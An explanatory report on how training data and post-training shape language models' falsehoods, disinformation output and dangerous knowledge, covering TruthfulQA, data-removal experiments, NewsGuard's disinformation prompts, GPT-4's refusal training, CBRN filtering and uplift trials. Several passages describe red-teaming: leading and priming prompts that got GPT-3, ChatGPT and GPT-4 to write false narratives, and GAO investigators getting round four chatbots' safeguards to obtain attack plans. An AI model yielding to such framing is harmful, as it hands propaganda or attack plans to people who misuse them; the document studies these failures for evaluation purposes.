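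The decline is also partly due to the scoring. Small models often gave uninformative answers, which the test counted as truthful. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size, from 14.2% for the smallest GPT-3 to 18.2% for the largest. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers weren't an option.

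In models that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind released soon after the test, truthfulness rose again at the largest sizes, though slowly. Anthropic's model still showed the earlier decline when its developers left out a step that trained it to be helpful and honest. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, did best among the new models. The decline seen in 2021 therefore looks like a property of models that only imitate text, and developers can counter it after pre-training. The questions and answers have been public for years, so a high score today may partly reflect memorization.

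Galactica scored 26% on the multiple-choice version, against 21% for OPT, an earlier Meta model trained on general text. Taylor and colleagues concluded from this low score that data alone does not explain why models struggle with the test. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Their corpus included all of Wikipedia, which describes many superstitions, and a model trained on research papers may never have learned the right answers to questions about mirrors and vampires.

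### Adding and removing the evidence for a fact

Finding out how much a model's knowledge depends on particular documents requires changing those documents and training the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2, an open model. The Allen Institute for AI has published its training data and many of its intermediate versions. The researchers looked for facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, that the model learned during a short stretch of early training. They then went back to the version before that stretch, swapped some of the documents and repeated the training.

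In one experiment, the researchers removed every document in the stretch that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". This affected 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. The model got fewer of the chosen facts right, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would have given. It stopped learning the facts completely only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either half, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the text. In both cases, its accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

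Conversely, when the researchers moved relevant documents forward from the next stretch, the model learned more of the chosen facts early, though not all of them.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tried exam questions, using search software to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. Removing these documents cut the smaller model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 89.8% to 48.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. On MMLU, a broader exam, accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 76.0%. They conclude that adding relevant documents does not guarantee learning and that removing them does not always prevent it.

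Some of the facts that survived may have come from earlier training, which the experiment left unchanged, or from documents that its searches missed. A developer who filtered the whole corpus might do better. The experiment also tested only true claims, and deletion may affect false ones differently. If the effect is the same, deleting the pages that link vaccines to autism would weaken the claim without erasing it. The method that did erase facts would require deleting every page that mentions vaccines or autism, including the research that refutes the link.

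### Why scientific error is hard to label

Before a developer can filter out false science, somebody has to decide what is false. This is difficult even for simple questions. *TruthfulQA* reports that an outsider who checked 100 of its questions disagreed with 7% of the answers, though it suggests that some of the mistakes may have been the outsider's. Research papers are much harder to judge, and they can be wrong in several ways.

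A formal retraction should make a paper easy to exclude from a corpus, but retraction can take years. In 1998 *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and it retracted the paper in 2010. Anyone building a corpus between those dates would have had no retraction notice to check, and a filter like Galactica's, which favours well-cited journals, would have let the paper through. Removing the paper later would still leave the articles that had already repeated its claims.

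Many more papers were reasonable when they appeared but have since been shown to be wrong. For most of the twentieth century doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes most of them. Journals don't retract papers for being out of date, and historians of medicine need the old ones. Where scientists still disagree, there is no later answer to check papers against. For years astronomers have got two different values for how fast the universe is expanding, depending on how they measure it, and filtering out either set of papers would mean treating the question as settled when it isn't.

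Selective publication causes a different kind of error. The Conversation notes that the scientific literature leans towards certainty and positive results. Suppose twenty laboratories test a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one of them will find that the drug works. If only that one publishes, the corpus gets an honest paper with a false conclusion. A filter can't correct this by deleting pages, because the nineteen negative results are missing from the corpus.

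Debunkings have the opposite problem, since they are accurate but contain the myth. A crude filter that removes pages recommending coughing for a heart attack would also remove pages that explain why it doesn't work. Keeping the debunking seems to carry little risk. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, models trained on corrected posts rarely asserted the false story. (Falsehoods that people plant on purpose, including medical ones, add a further difficulty, because their authors can write them to look like sound research.)

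A developer could also keep a doubtful paper and add a note saying when it was written or that it was retracted. This would preserve the historical record, and the model could learn to treat the paper's claims differently. But someone would still have to know which papers need a note, and the notes wouldn't have stopped Galactica from inventing papers.

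## ChatGPT, November 2022: fears of political falsehood on demand

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks after Meta launched Galactica and quickly withdrew it. Galactica's critics complained about errors that its users hadn't asked for. With ChatGPT, many researchers worried more that people would deliberately use it to produce well-written political lies cheaply. Researchers had raised this fear since 2019, and several linked it to the models' training data. On the evidence so far, chatbots have helped propagandists less than people feared, but they often give wrong answers to voters who ask sincere questions.

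### Warnings about GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It kept only links with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval, as a sign that people found the page worthwhile. GPT-2 did better on subjects that the data covered well, so politics was likely to be one of its better subjects. About half of its samples were reasonable on much-discussed topics such as Brexit, while it could do badly on technical topics.

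OpenAI then adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions so that people had time to study each one. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared bigger ones with selected partners. It released the full model that November and reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Karma measures popularity, which is a poor guide to truth. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) checked what this method had let in. OpenAI had not published the pages' addresses, so the researchers matched 2.3 million of GPT-2's training documents to an open imitation of the corpus that included them. At least 272,000 came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for reliability. Reddit users had shared at least 63,000 on forums that Reddit had banned or restricted, about 40,000 of them on The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum. These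 counts don't show how many pages were false, since people on such forums also share ordinary news.

In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) of the Middlebury Institute in California tested whether extremists could use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Their centre had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 for 10 to 12 hours to make it write extremist manifestos, but GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt. When they asked GPT-3 neutral questions about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a satanic elite, its answers were mostly factual, including that there is no evidence that "Q" is a military intelligence official. When they put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the same questions, the model answered that QAnon is a high-level government insider.

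McGuffie and Newhouse concluded that GPT-3 had gained a deep knowledge of extremist communities from its training, and that a short prompt could bias this knowledge. They took their examples from the first or second attempt, so these were not rare successes. But they didn't inspect the training data, and GPT-3's neutral answers read like newspaper coverage, so removing extremist forums from the data might have left much of the knowledge in place. They showed that GPT-3 could write propaganda, but they didn't test the texts on readers, so they didn't show that it could recruit anybody.

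*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, is the best-known early warning. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings together forms of language from its training data without any reference to meaning. The paper argues that a web corpus isn't representative just because it is large. Much of its evidence is about who writes online. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29, and in surveys of Wikipedia's editors, 8.8% to 15% were women. Harassment drives other people away from large sites, and filters such as C4's blocklist remove some of what they write elsewhere.

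From this, Bender and colleagues concluded that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training data than in the general population. That may be true, but none of these figures measures it. Young men on a forum are not necessarily white supremacists. The most direct evidence they cite about dangerous text is the count by Gehman and colleagues, which includes no comparison with the general population. Bender and colleagues also describe all 272,000 documents as coming from unreliable sites, although some of the sites had mixed ratings. Their practical advice, that developers should collect only as much data as they can document, does not depend on their claim about how common these views are. They also warned that extremists could fill recruitment boards with machine-written posts from fake members to make newcomers feel surrounded by like-minded people.

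Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, put less blame on the data. They agreed that web corpora contain many false statements, some of them from novels and jokes never meant as fact. But they argued that a corpus of true sentences would not solve the problem, which Kalai and colleagues proved four years later. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat". They classed false answers as an "observed" risk and cheap disinformation only as an "anticipated" one, and mentioned a forecast that hiring people to write it would remain cheaper. They also suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it.

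### The first months of ChatGPT

Warnings increased sharply once anyone could try the technology. The New York Times' *Disinformation Researchers Raise Alarms About A.I. Chatbots* (2023) quotes Gordon Crovitz, who helped run NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. He expected ChatGPT to be the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation ever seen on the internet. Other researchers predicted that chatbots would adapt conspiracy theories to each reader in conversation and remove the clumsy grammar that often exposes foreign propaganda.

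Defences against political falsehoods looked weak. OpenAI's tool for detecting machine-written text caught only 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and its moderation tool did not identify political material. Some conservative commentators complained instead of liberal bias, because ChatGPT had refused to write a poem about Donald Trump but had written a glowing one about Joe Biden.

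Crovitz was relying on an experiment by his own company. Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023), in *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, took 100 false narratives from NewsGuard's database of 1,131. They chose narratives NewsGuard had published before 2022, because ChatGPT's training data mostly ended in 2021. The subjects included vaccines, school shootings and China's treatment of the Uyghurs. For each narrative they wrote a leading prompt, often a request for an article or script in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, a partisan outlet or a state broadcaster. One prompt asked for a column by Alex Jones, the founder of InfoWars, claiming that students at the 2018 Parkland school shooting were actors. For some narratives they needed as many as five attempts to get ChatGPT to produce the false claim.

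ChatGPT wrote 80 of the 100 pieces NewsGuard requested. Some included falsehoods that were not in the prompt. An article in favour of treating Covid-19 with ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug, claimed that a trial had found the drug cut hospital admissions by up to 83%, but NewsGuard could find no such study. ChatGPT refused the other 20 requests even after repeated attempts. When asked to write an article as Trump about how Barack Obama was born in Kenya, it replied that the theory had been "repeatedly debunked".

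In March 2023 NewsGuard gave the same prompts to GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Despite OpenAI's Promises, the Company's New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently*, report that GPT-4 produced all 100 narratives. Only 23 of its answers had a disclaimer, compared with 51 of the earlier model's. GPT-4's articles were also generally longer and more detailed. In a piece about the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, it named a victim's father and the type of rifle, while the older model's version was vague.

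### What NewsGuard's prompts measured

Brewster and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show what a propagandist could get, not what an ordinary user would encounter, and they succeeded. Because the prompts asked for falsehoods, the count of 80 or 100 measures how often a model wrote them on request, and the articles show how fluently it did so. The test included no neutral questions, so it does not show how the model would answer one. McGuffie and Newhouse did ask some, and a single model gave factual or conspiratorial answers depending on the prompt. ChatGPT's refusals also suggest that it had learned the true version of at least some of these stories.

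GPT-4's perfect score is hard to interpret for another reason. The Sandy Hook prompt told the model to leave out any evidence against the theory, and another prompt asked for a paragraph compelling enough to put an unvaccinated person off the Covid-19 vaccine. The older model added disclaimers to both answers anyway, so part of the difference between the two models is that GPT-4 was better at following instructions. That makes GPT-4 more useful to a propagandist, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 had absorbed more falsehoods.

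OpenAI's internal tests had found GPT-4 40% more likely to give factual answers and 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, such as dangerous instructions. NewsGuard presented its result as contradicting these figures, but they can all be right because the tests used different kinds of requests.

The training data probably mattered less than people feared. Many prompts contained the whole false claim. One gave a three-sentence summary of the theory that undercover federal agents had helped to plan the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A model that had not been trained on the theory could have turned that summary into a blog post. The training data presumably supplied Jones's manner and details such as the father's name, but both also appear in honest reporting about him and the shooting. Without any disinformation in its training data, GPT-4 could probably still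 have written most of the articles, though some would have been duller.

The exact figures also varied between tests. In February 2023, The New York Times repeated the experiment with a sample of the prompts, and ChatGPT produced disinformation in only 33% of cases. NewsGuard responded that OpenAI was constantly changing ChatGPT, and that it might answer differently if a user kept entering misinformation. The scoring was strict, since an answer with a false claim counted as misinformation even if it went on to debunk the claim.

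NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results, because alarming figures about chatbots advertise its product. It sells reliability ratings for news sources, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes, and in May 2026 it announced that these ratings now appear in responses from ChatGPT and Gemini. Its database of false narratives is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the whole test.

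That is a reason to read the numbers carefully, but OpenAI had acknowledged the risk. In a 2019 paper, its researchers warned that GPT-2 could lower the cost of disinformation campaigns. (NewsGuard mistakenly describes this as a warning about ChatGPT, which did not exist yet.) As Arvanitis and colleagues point out, OpenAI said in its GPT-4 report that it expected the new model to be better than GPT-3 at producing realistic, targeted content, and so more at risk of being misused to mislead people. OpenAI's rules for users prohibited disinformation, but in March 2023 little in the model itself enforced them.

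### Use in influence campaigns

Propagandists did start using chat models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts linked to five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The operations had used its models to write comments and articles, translate them and correct their grammar. OpenAI found no sign that this had won them a meaningfully larger audience, but it can see only its own users and has a reason to play down the harm.

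*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, provides independent evidence. It examines DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, before and after the site began using OpenAI's technology in 2023. Afterwards the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Crovitz and others were therefore right that the technology would make propaganda cheaper to produce, but the study does not show that this changed anyone's vote.

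The site mainly used the model to rewrite other outlets' articles with a political slant. The operators supplied both the articles and the slant, so cleaner training data would have done little to stop them. Even with easily generated text, propagandists still need accounts that platforms don't delete and readers who pay attention, which may be why the effects have looked modest. However, both pieces of evidence are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models write better and can run many accounts with little supervision.

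### Wrong answers to sincere questions

Ordinary errors matter more now because so many people rely on chatbots. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

In January 2024 a group of election officials and AI researchers asked five models, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2, basic questions about voting, such as where to find the nearest polling place. The group did not try to coax the models into giving false answers, but all five failed to varying degrees, according to Fortune (2024).

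Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, published a much larger audit in May 2026, for which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. The second figure is more useful, because the two together imply that at least 54% failed only on bias or sources, where the grade depends more on the grader's judgement.

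Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives Forum AI's scores for factual accuracy as 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. These average about 71%, which implies errors in 29% of answers rather than 36%, so the scores probably cover other topics as well as elections. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots often sounded misleadingly confident when they were wrong.

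Questions about how to vote produced fewer errors. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Dewey Square Group, working for a nonprofit, tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy again depended heavily on the chatbot. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. States United's *AI and Elections*, a separate study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, found that accuracy was improving but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

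An error rate of 5.9% is low compared with the 80% NewsGuard reported, but these errors reach people who want the truth and have no particular reason to doubt the answer. Weidinger and colleagues' ranking of the two risks has held up well.

### Errors from training and errors from search

When NewsGuard ran its first test, ChatGPT answered from its training alone. Most chatbots can now search the web, so a false answer that the model didn't invent may come from either its training data or a web page it retrieved.

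Auditors who score finished answers usually can't tell what caused an error. In one of Dewey Square's examples, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. The model might have learned them from a page about an earlier election, where they were correct, found that page through search, or made them up. A researcher can narrow down the cause by repeating the question with search switched off, or by asking about events after training ended.

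In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on events too recent to be in their training data. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked the chatbots 2,100 questions based on that day's BBC reports in six regional services. The best systems got over 90% right on multiple-choice questions, but lost 11% to 13% when they had to answer freely. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, adds that accuracy was weaker in Hindi and fell sharply when a question contained a slightly wrong premise. OpenAI had admitted a similar weakness in GPT-4, which it called too gullible about users' false statements, and access to the day's news evidently doesn't fix it.

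Search can also bring slanted sources into chatbots' answers. In September 2026 NewsGuard examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown, 81 of them (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site that resembles a local newspaper, and only one of those 81 identified such a site as partisan. The same problem arose with foreign propaganda in NewsGuard's 2025 test of Russian narratives.

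Chatbots can judge political claims much more accurately when they are given better sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to judge such claims and gave them summaries of relevant articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best set-up reached a macro F1 score of 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. (Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each possible verdict, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one.) The researchers concluded that the main limit was access to the right information rather than reasoning. Many of the summaries must have contained the verdict, so the test partly measured whether a model could use an answer it had been given. Even so, for claims about current politics, a developer can probably prevent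 more errors by improving what the chatbot looks up than by cleaning its training data. Neither measure would stop a user who supplies a false claim and asks for an article based on it.

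## GPT-4, March 2023: erotic text filtered out, dangerous advice refused

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the developer's precautions. The card covers dangerous requests, such as how to make a toxic chemical or plan an attack. Erotica is the only harmful text that OpenAI clearly reports filtering out of the pre-training corpus. For other harmful material, it relied mainly on training GPT-4 to refuse requests, which changed the model's answers but probably left most of what it had learned in place.

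### A narrow filter

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the filter in three sentences. OpenAI used its own classifiers and a word list to find documents that probably contained "inappropriate erotic content", then deleted them. A passage on privacy adds that OpenAI removed personal information "where feasible". The card doesn't define "inappropriate" or give the amount of text deleted, so outsiders can't tell whether this filter also caught medical and legal pages, as C4's blocklist did.

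It is unclear whether OpenAI filtered out anything besides erotic text. The card's introduction mentions reducing "certain kinds of content that violate our usage policies", with erotic content as an example, while the detailed description mentions only erotic text. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open corpus of three trillion tokens, interprets the card as describing a broader filter. It seems more likely that OpenAI filtered only erotic text, since it had good reason to mention a filter for weapons or hate speech in a document about safety.

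*Dolma* also lists what OpenAI disclosed about the rest of the corpus, with "N/A" for size, quality filtering, deduplication and personal data. The "N/A" for personal data is apparently an oversight, since it misses the remark about privacy. OpenAI said it withheld such details for reasons of competition and safety. Even so, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a scorecard in the university's index of developer transparency, gives GPT-4 the point for describing its harmful-data filter. A developer can also earn that point by reporting that it does no such filtering.

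OpenAI did not explain why it singled out erotica. One likely reason is that, as with C4, simple filters find erotic text much more easily than weapon instructions.

### What the early model answered and the released model declined

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it, with help from more than 50 outside experts. The GPT-4 System Card compares two versions of the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions but added few safeguards. It trained GPT-4-launch, the version it released, to be harmless as well as helpful. Both had the same pre-training, so the corpus can't be the reason they answer differently.

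OpenAI published several requests with the answers from an early version of GPT-4 and from the released model. The early model offered ways to kill many people cheaply, explained how to make a dangerous chemical at home, and gave advice on buying guns without a licence, laundering money and hiding self-harm. It also wrote a recruiting message for al-Qaeda and a profile for a white nationalist. The released model refused all of these requests. But when asked for an antisemitic message that would escape a platform's moderators, it wrote a vaguer statement of dislike. OpenAI hand-picked these examples and cut the most dangerous parts, so they don't show how often the models failed or whether the early model's instructions would have worked.

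GPT-4 learned to refuse partly through the usual post-training on example answers and human preferences. For harmful requests, OpenAI added a second reward. A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content, and OpenAI rewarded answers in the right class. To limit needless refusals, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permissible ones that were as similar as possible, and trained GPT-4 not to refuse those.

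This changed the model's behaviour. Besides the 82% drop in answers to disallowed requests, OpenAI reports that GPT-4 produced toxic text in 0.73% of cases on the RealToxicityPrompts test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But both figures compare GPT-4 with an older model, so they don't isolate the effect of the refusal training.

All of this training adjusts the model's answers, and none of it finds and deletes dangerous facts. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives some evidence that knowledge in general survives. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, and the average score was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. In AP Biology, an American school exam, the score fell from 98.3% to 96.7%, and in AP Chemistry it rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. Scores on single exams rose or fell by up to 13 points, but most of the exams had no more than 100 questions, so some of that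 is noise. None of them covered weapons, so this is only indirect evidence about dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI reports that training GPT-4 against false answers raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, to about 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. Exam scores suggest that the model knew about as much after this training as before. If so, the training must mostly have changed which of its learned answers the model gave. Refusal training probably works similarly. The early model had learned enough to attempt the dangerous requests, and a user who got past the released model's refusals could expect to get much the same knowledge. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were "brittle in some cases".

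### What developers disclosed after GPT-4

OpenAI later disclosed broader filtering. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI used classifiers to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or "information hazards", including hateful and violent text, child sexual abuse material and CBRN material. OpenAI still described this as an extra layer of defence and did most of its safety work after pre-training, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". This argument, like the others for broad data, is more convincing for hate speech than for detailed weapons knowledge.

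A year later, OpenAI had a stronger reason to filter because it was releasing two open-weight models. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it warned that it would have no way to revoke access if attackers fine-tuned away the refusals. It therefore filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o.

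OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger model itself, as an attacker might. Even this version did not reach the company's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which it sets at meaningful help to a novice. That is reassuring about the model, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because OpenAI did not compare it with an otherwise identical model that had seen the unfiltered text. (Two experiments from the same month did make such comparisons, on smaller models.)

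OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss and described its data filtering more vaguely. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions filters against "harmful or sensitive content", such as sexual content involving minors, but its account of the training data doesn't mention CBRN. OpenAI may well have kept the older filter. But it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" risk in biology and chemistry as a precaution, so it evidently did not expect filtering to keep the model safely below that level.

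OpenAI also changed how it handled dual-use questions with GPT-5. Earlier models either helped or refused, depending on whether the request looked acceptable, which worked badly when the user's purpose was unclear. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, which are as helpful as possible without containing dangerous detail. A biology student might get a general explanation of a method but no protocol. This only works if the model has learned a good deal about the subject and can identify which details to leave out.

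Other developers' descriptions are short too. Google's *Gemma* (2024) reports using rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content", without listing the harms. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) mentions deduplication and classification of the training data but not what the classifiers were meant to detect. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (2024) that the specifics of commercial developers' training data "are not entirely available to the public".

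| Model | What the developer reports filtering | Mentions weapons text? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Erotic text, some personal data | No |
| Gemma (2024) | "Harmful or low-quality" text, some personal and sensitive data | No |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | CBRN, hate, violence, child sexual abuse material, personal data | Yes |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Harmful text, especially hazardous biology | Yes |
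| GPT-5 (August 2025) | "Harmful or sensitive" text, personal data | No |
| Beam (November 2026) | "Not safe for work" text, personal data | No |

Beam is the most surprising entry, because it is an open-weight model that came out more than a year after gpt-oss. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection writes that its future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which implies that it had no special filter for weapons text this time. Reflection wrote separate quality rules for mathematics, code and science after finding that a standard set would have removed 80% to 88% of the web text on those subjects in its final mix. This was sensible for a model meant for coding and reasoning, but keeping more science may also mean keeping more dual-use science.

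Reflection also tested Beam's knowledge with the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models. Expert biologists had a median score below 31% on questions from their own fields.

All 13 models beat that score, and the lowest got 48.3%. One of them was gpt-oss-120b, so a model whose training data OpenAI had filtered for hazardous biology still did better than the typical expert. It might have scored higher without the filter, and OpenAI may have deliberately kept material on the practical skills the questions cover, since legitimate researchers need them. Still, the result suggests that a developer can filter training data for CBRN content and end up with a model that knows a good deal about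 pathogens.

Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because comparable open models already had similar abilities. OpenAI used the same argument for gpt-oss, after finding that existing open models nearly matched even its fine-tuned version on most biology tests. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but gpt-oss is now one of the models that Reflection compares Beam with, and Beam will presumably be a comparison for the next release. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than what is already available, the biological abilities of open models can increase greatly over many releases, even if no single release adds much.

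### If the recipes are already online

A common objection to this filtering is that the dangerous text came from the public web. Someone who wants weapon instructions can search for them, so deleting them from the training data harms the model's legitimate users and hardly slows an attacker. The objection has some merit, especially for simple weapons and for chatbots that can search the web.

OpenAI tested a version of this objection before releasing GPT-4. Its testers researched questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished faster with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to provide public but hard-to-find information in a form that non-experts can understand.

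The testers also found that GPT-4's answers were often too vague or impractical to use, or had errors that could delay or sabotage an attacker's project. Longer answers tended to be less accurate. The model repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity, so false text on the web may have made it less useful to an attacker on this subject. OpenAI also stressed that building a weapon takes more than information, and that materials and equipment are often harder to get. The card doesn't give the number of questions or testers, so the comparison with search engines is better read as an example of what can happen than as a measurement.

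### Trials with people

Researchers have since run controlled trials to measure this help, which they call uplift. Usually one group gets a model and the internet, another gets only the internet, and the researchers compare the two groups' work.

In January 2024 RAND, an American think tank, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Over seven weeks, twelve teams of about three people planned hypothetical biological attacks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a chat model. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

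OpenAI published a bigger trial the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists were given a version that did not refuse requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI said the evidence showed at most a mild uplift and asked for more research.

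Newer models have improved people's written work more. For its Claude Opus 4 system card in May 2025, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of the model without safeguards scored 63%. Each group had only eight to ten people, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to chat models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet.

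Laboratory work is a much harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Of those with chat models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. Reading a correct protocol evidently doesn't teach people how to handle cells, and the models of 2025 made up for little of that inexperience. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result may not hold for current ones.

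In the trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 20 people with no scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used an early version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. An expert graded the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

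Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant, yet it concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no internet-only group and so couldn't show whether either model was more useful than a search engine. The groups were also too small to rule out occasional success. If a quarter of all novices could succeed with a model, a group of ten would still contain no successes about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$). For a weapon that could kill very many people, the one participant who scored 56 matters more than the median of zero.

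On this evidence, the objection that everything is online was quite strong for the models of 2023. It has since become much weaker for planning and research, but still has some support for laboratory work. None of these trials included a model whose developer had removed the dangerous text before training, so they measure how much a model helps people but not how much of that help depends on training on that text.

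### How well refusals hold up

A developer that leaves dangerous knowledge in a model relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. The conversations contained hints of a motive, such as racist or misogynist language, that a chatbot could have noticed.

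Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped, and only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of the attack, in 76% of its responses. The differences between chatbots show that other developers could have done better with existing methods. The figures are weaker evidence about training data, because Perplexity is built around web search and planning an attack takes many ordinary facts about places and products, which no developer would remove from a corpus.

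The second test dealt with users who try to get past the refusals. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how investigators tested the four most used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, in spring 2026. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a homemade bomb and two to an attack on the electricity grid. In all four tests, safeguards denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them every time with common techniques and had a detailed plan from each platform in less than 12 hours.

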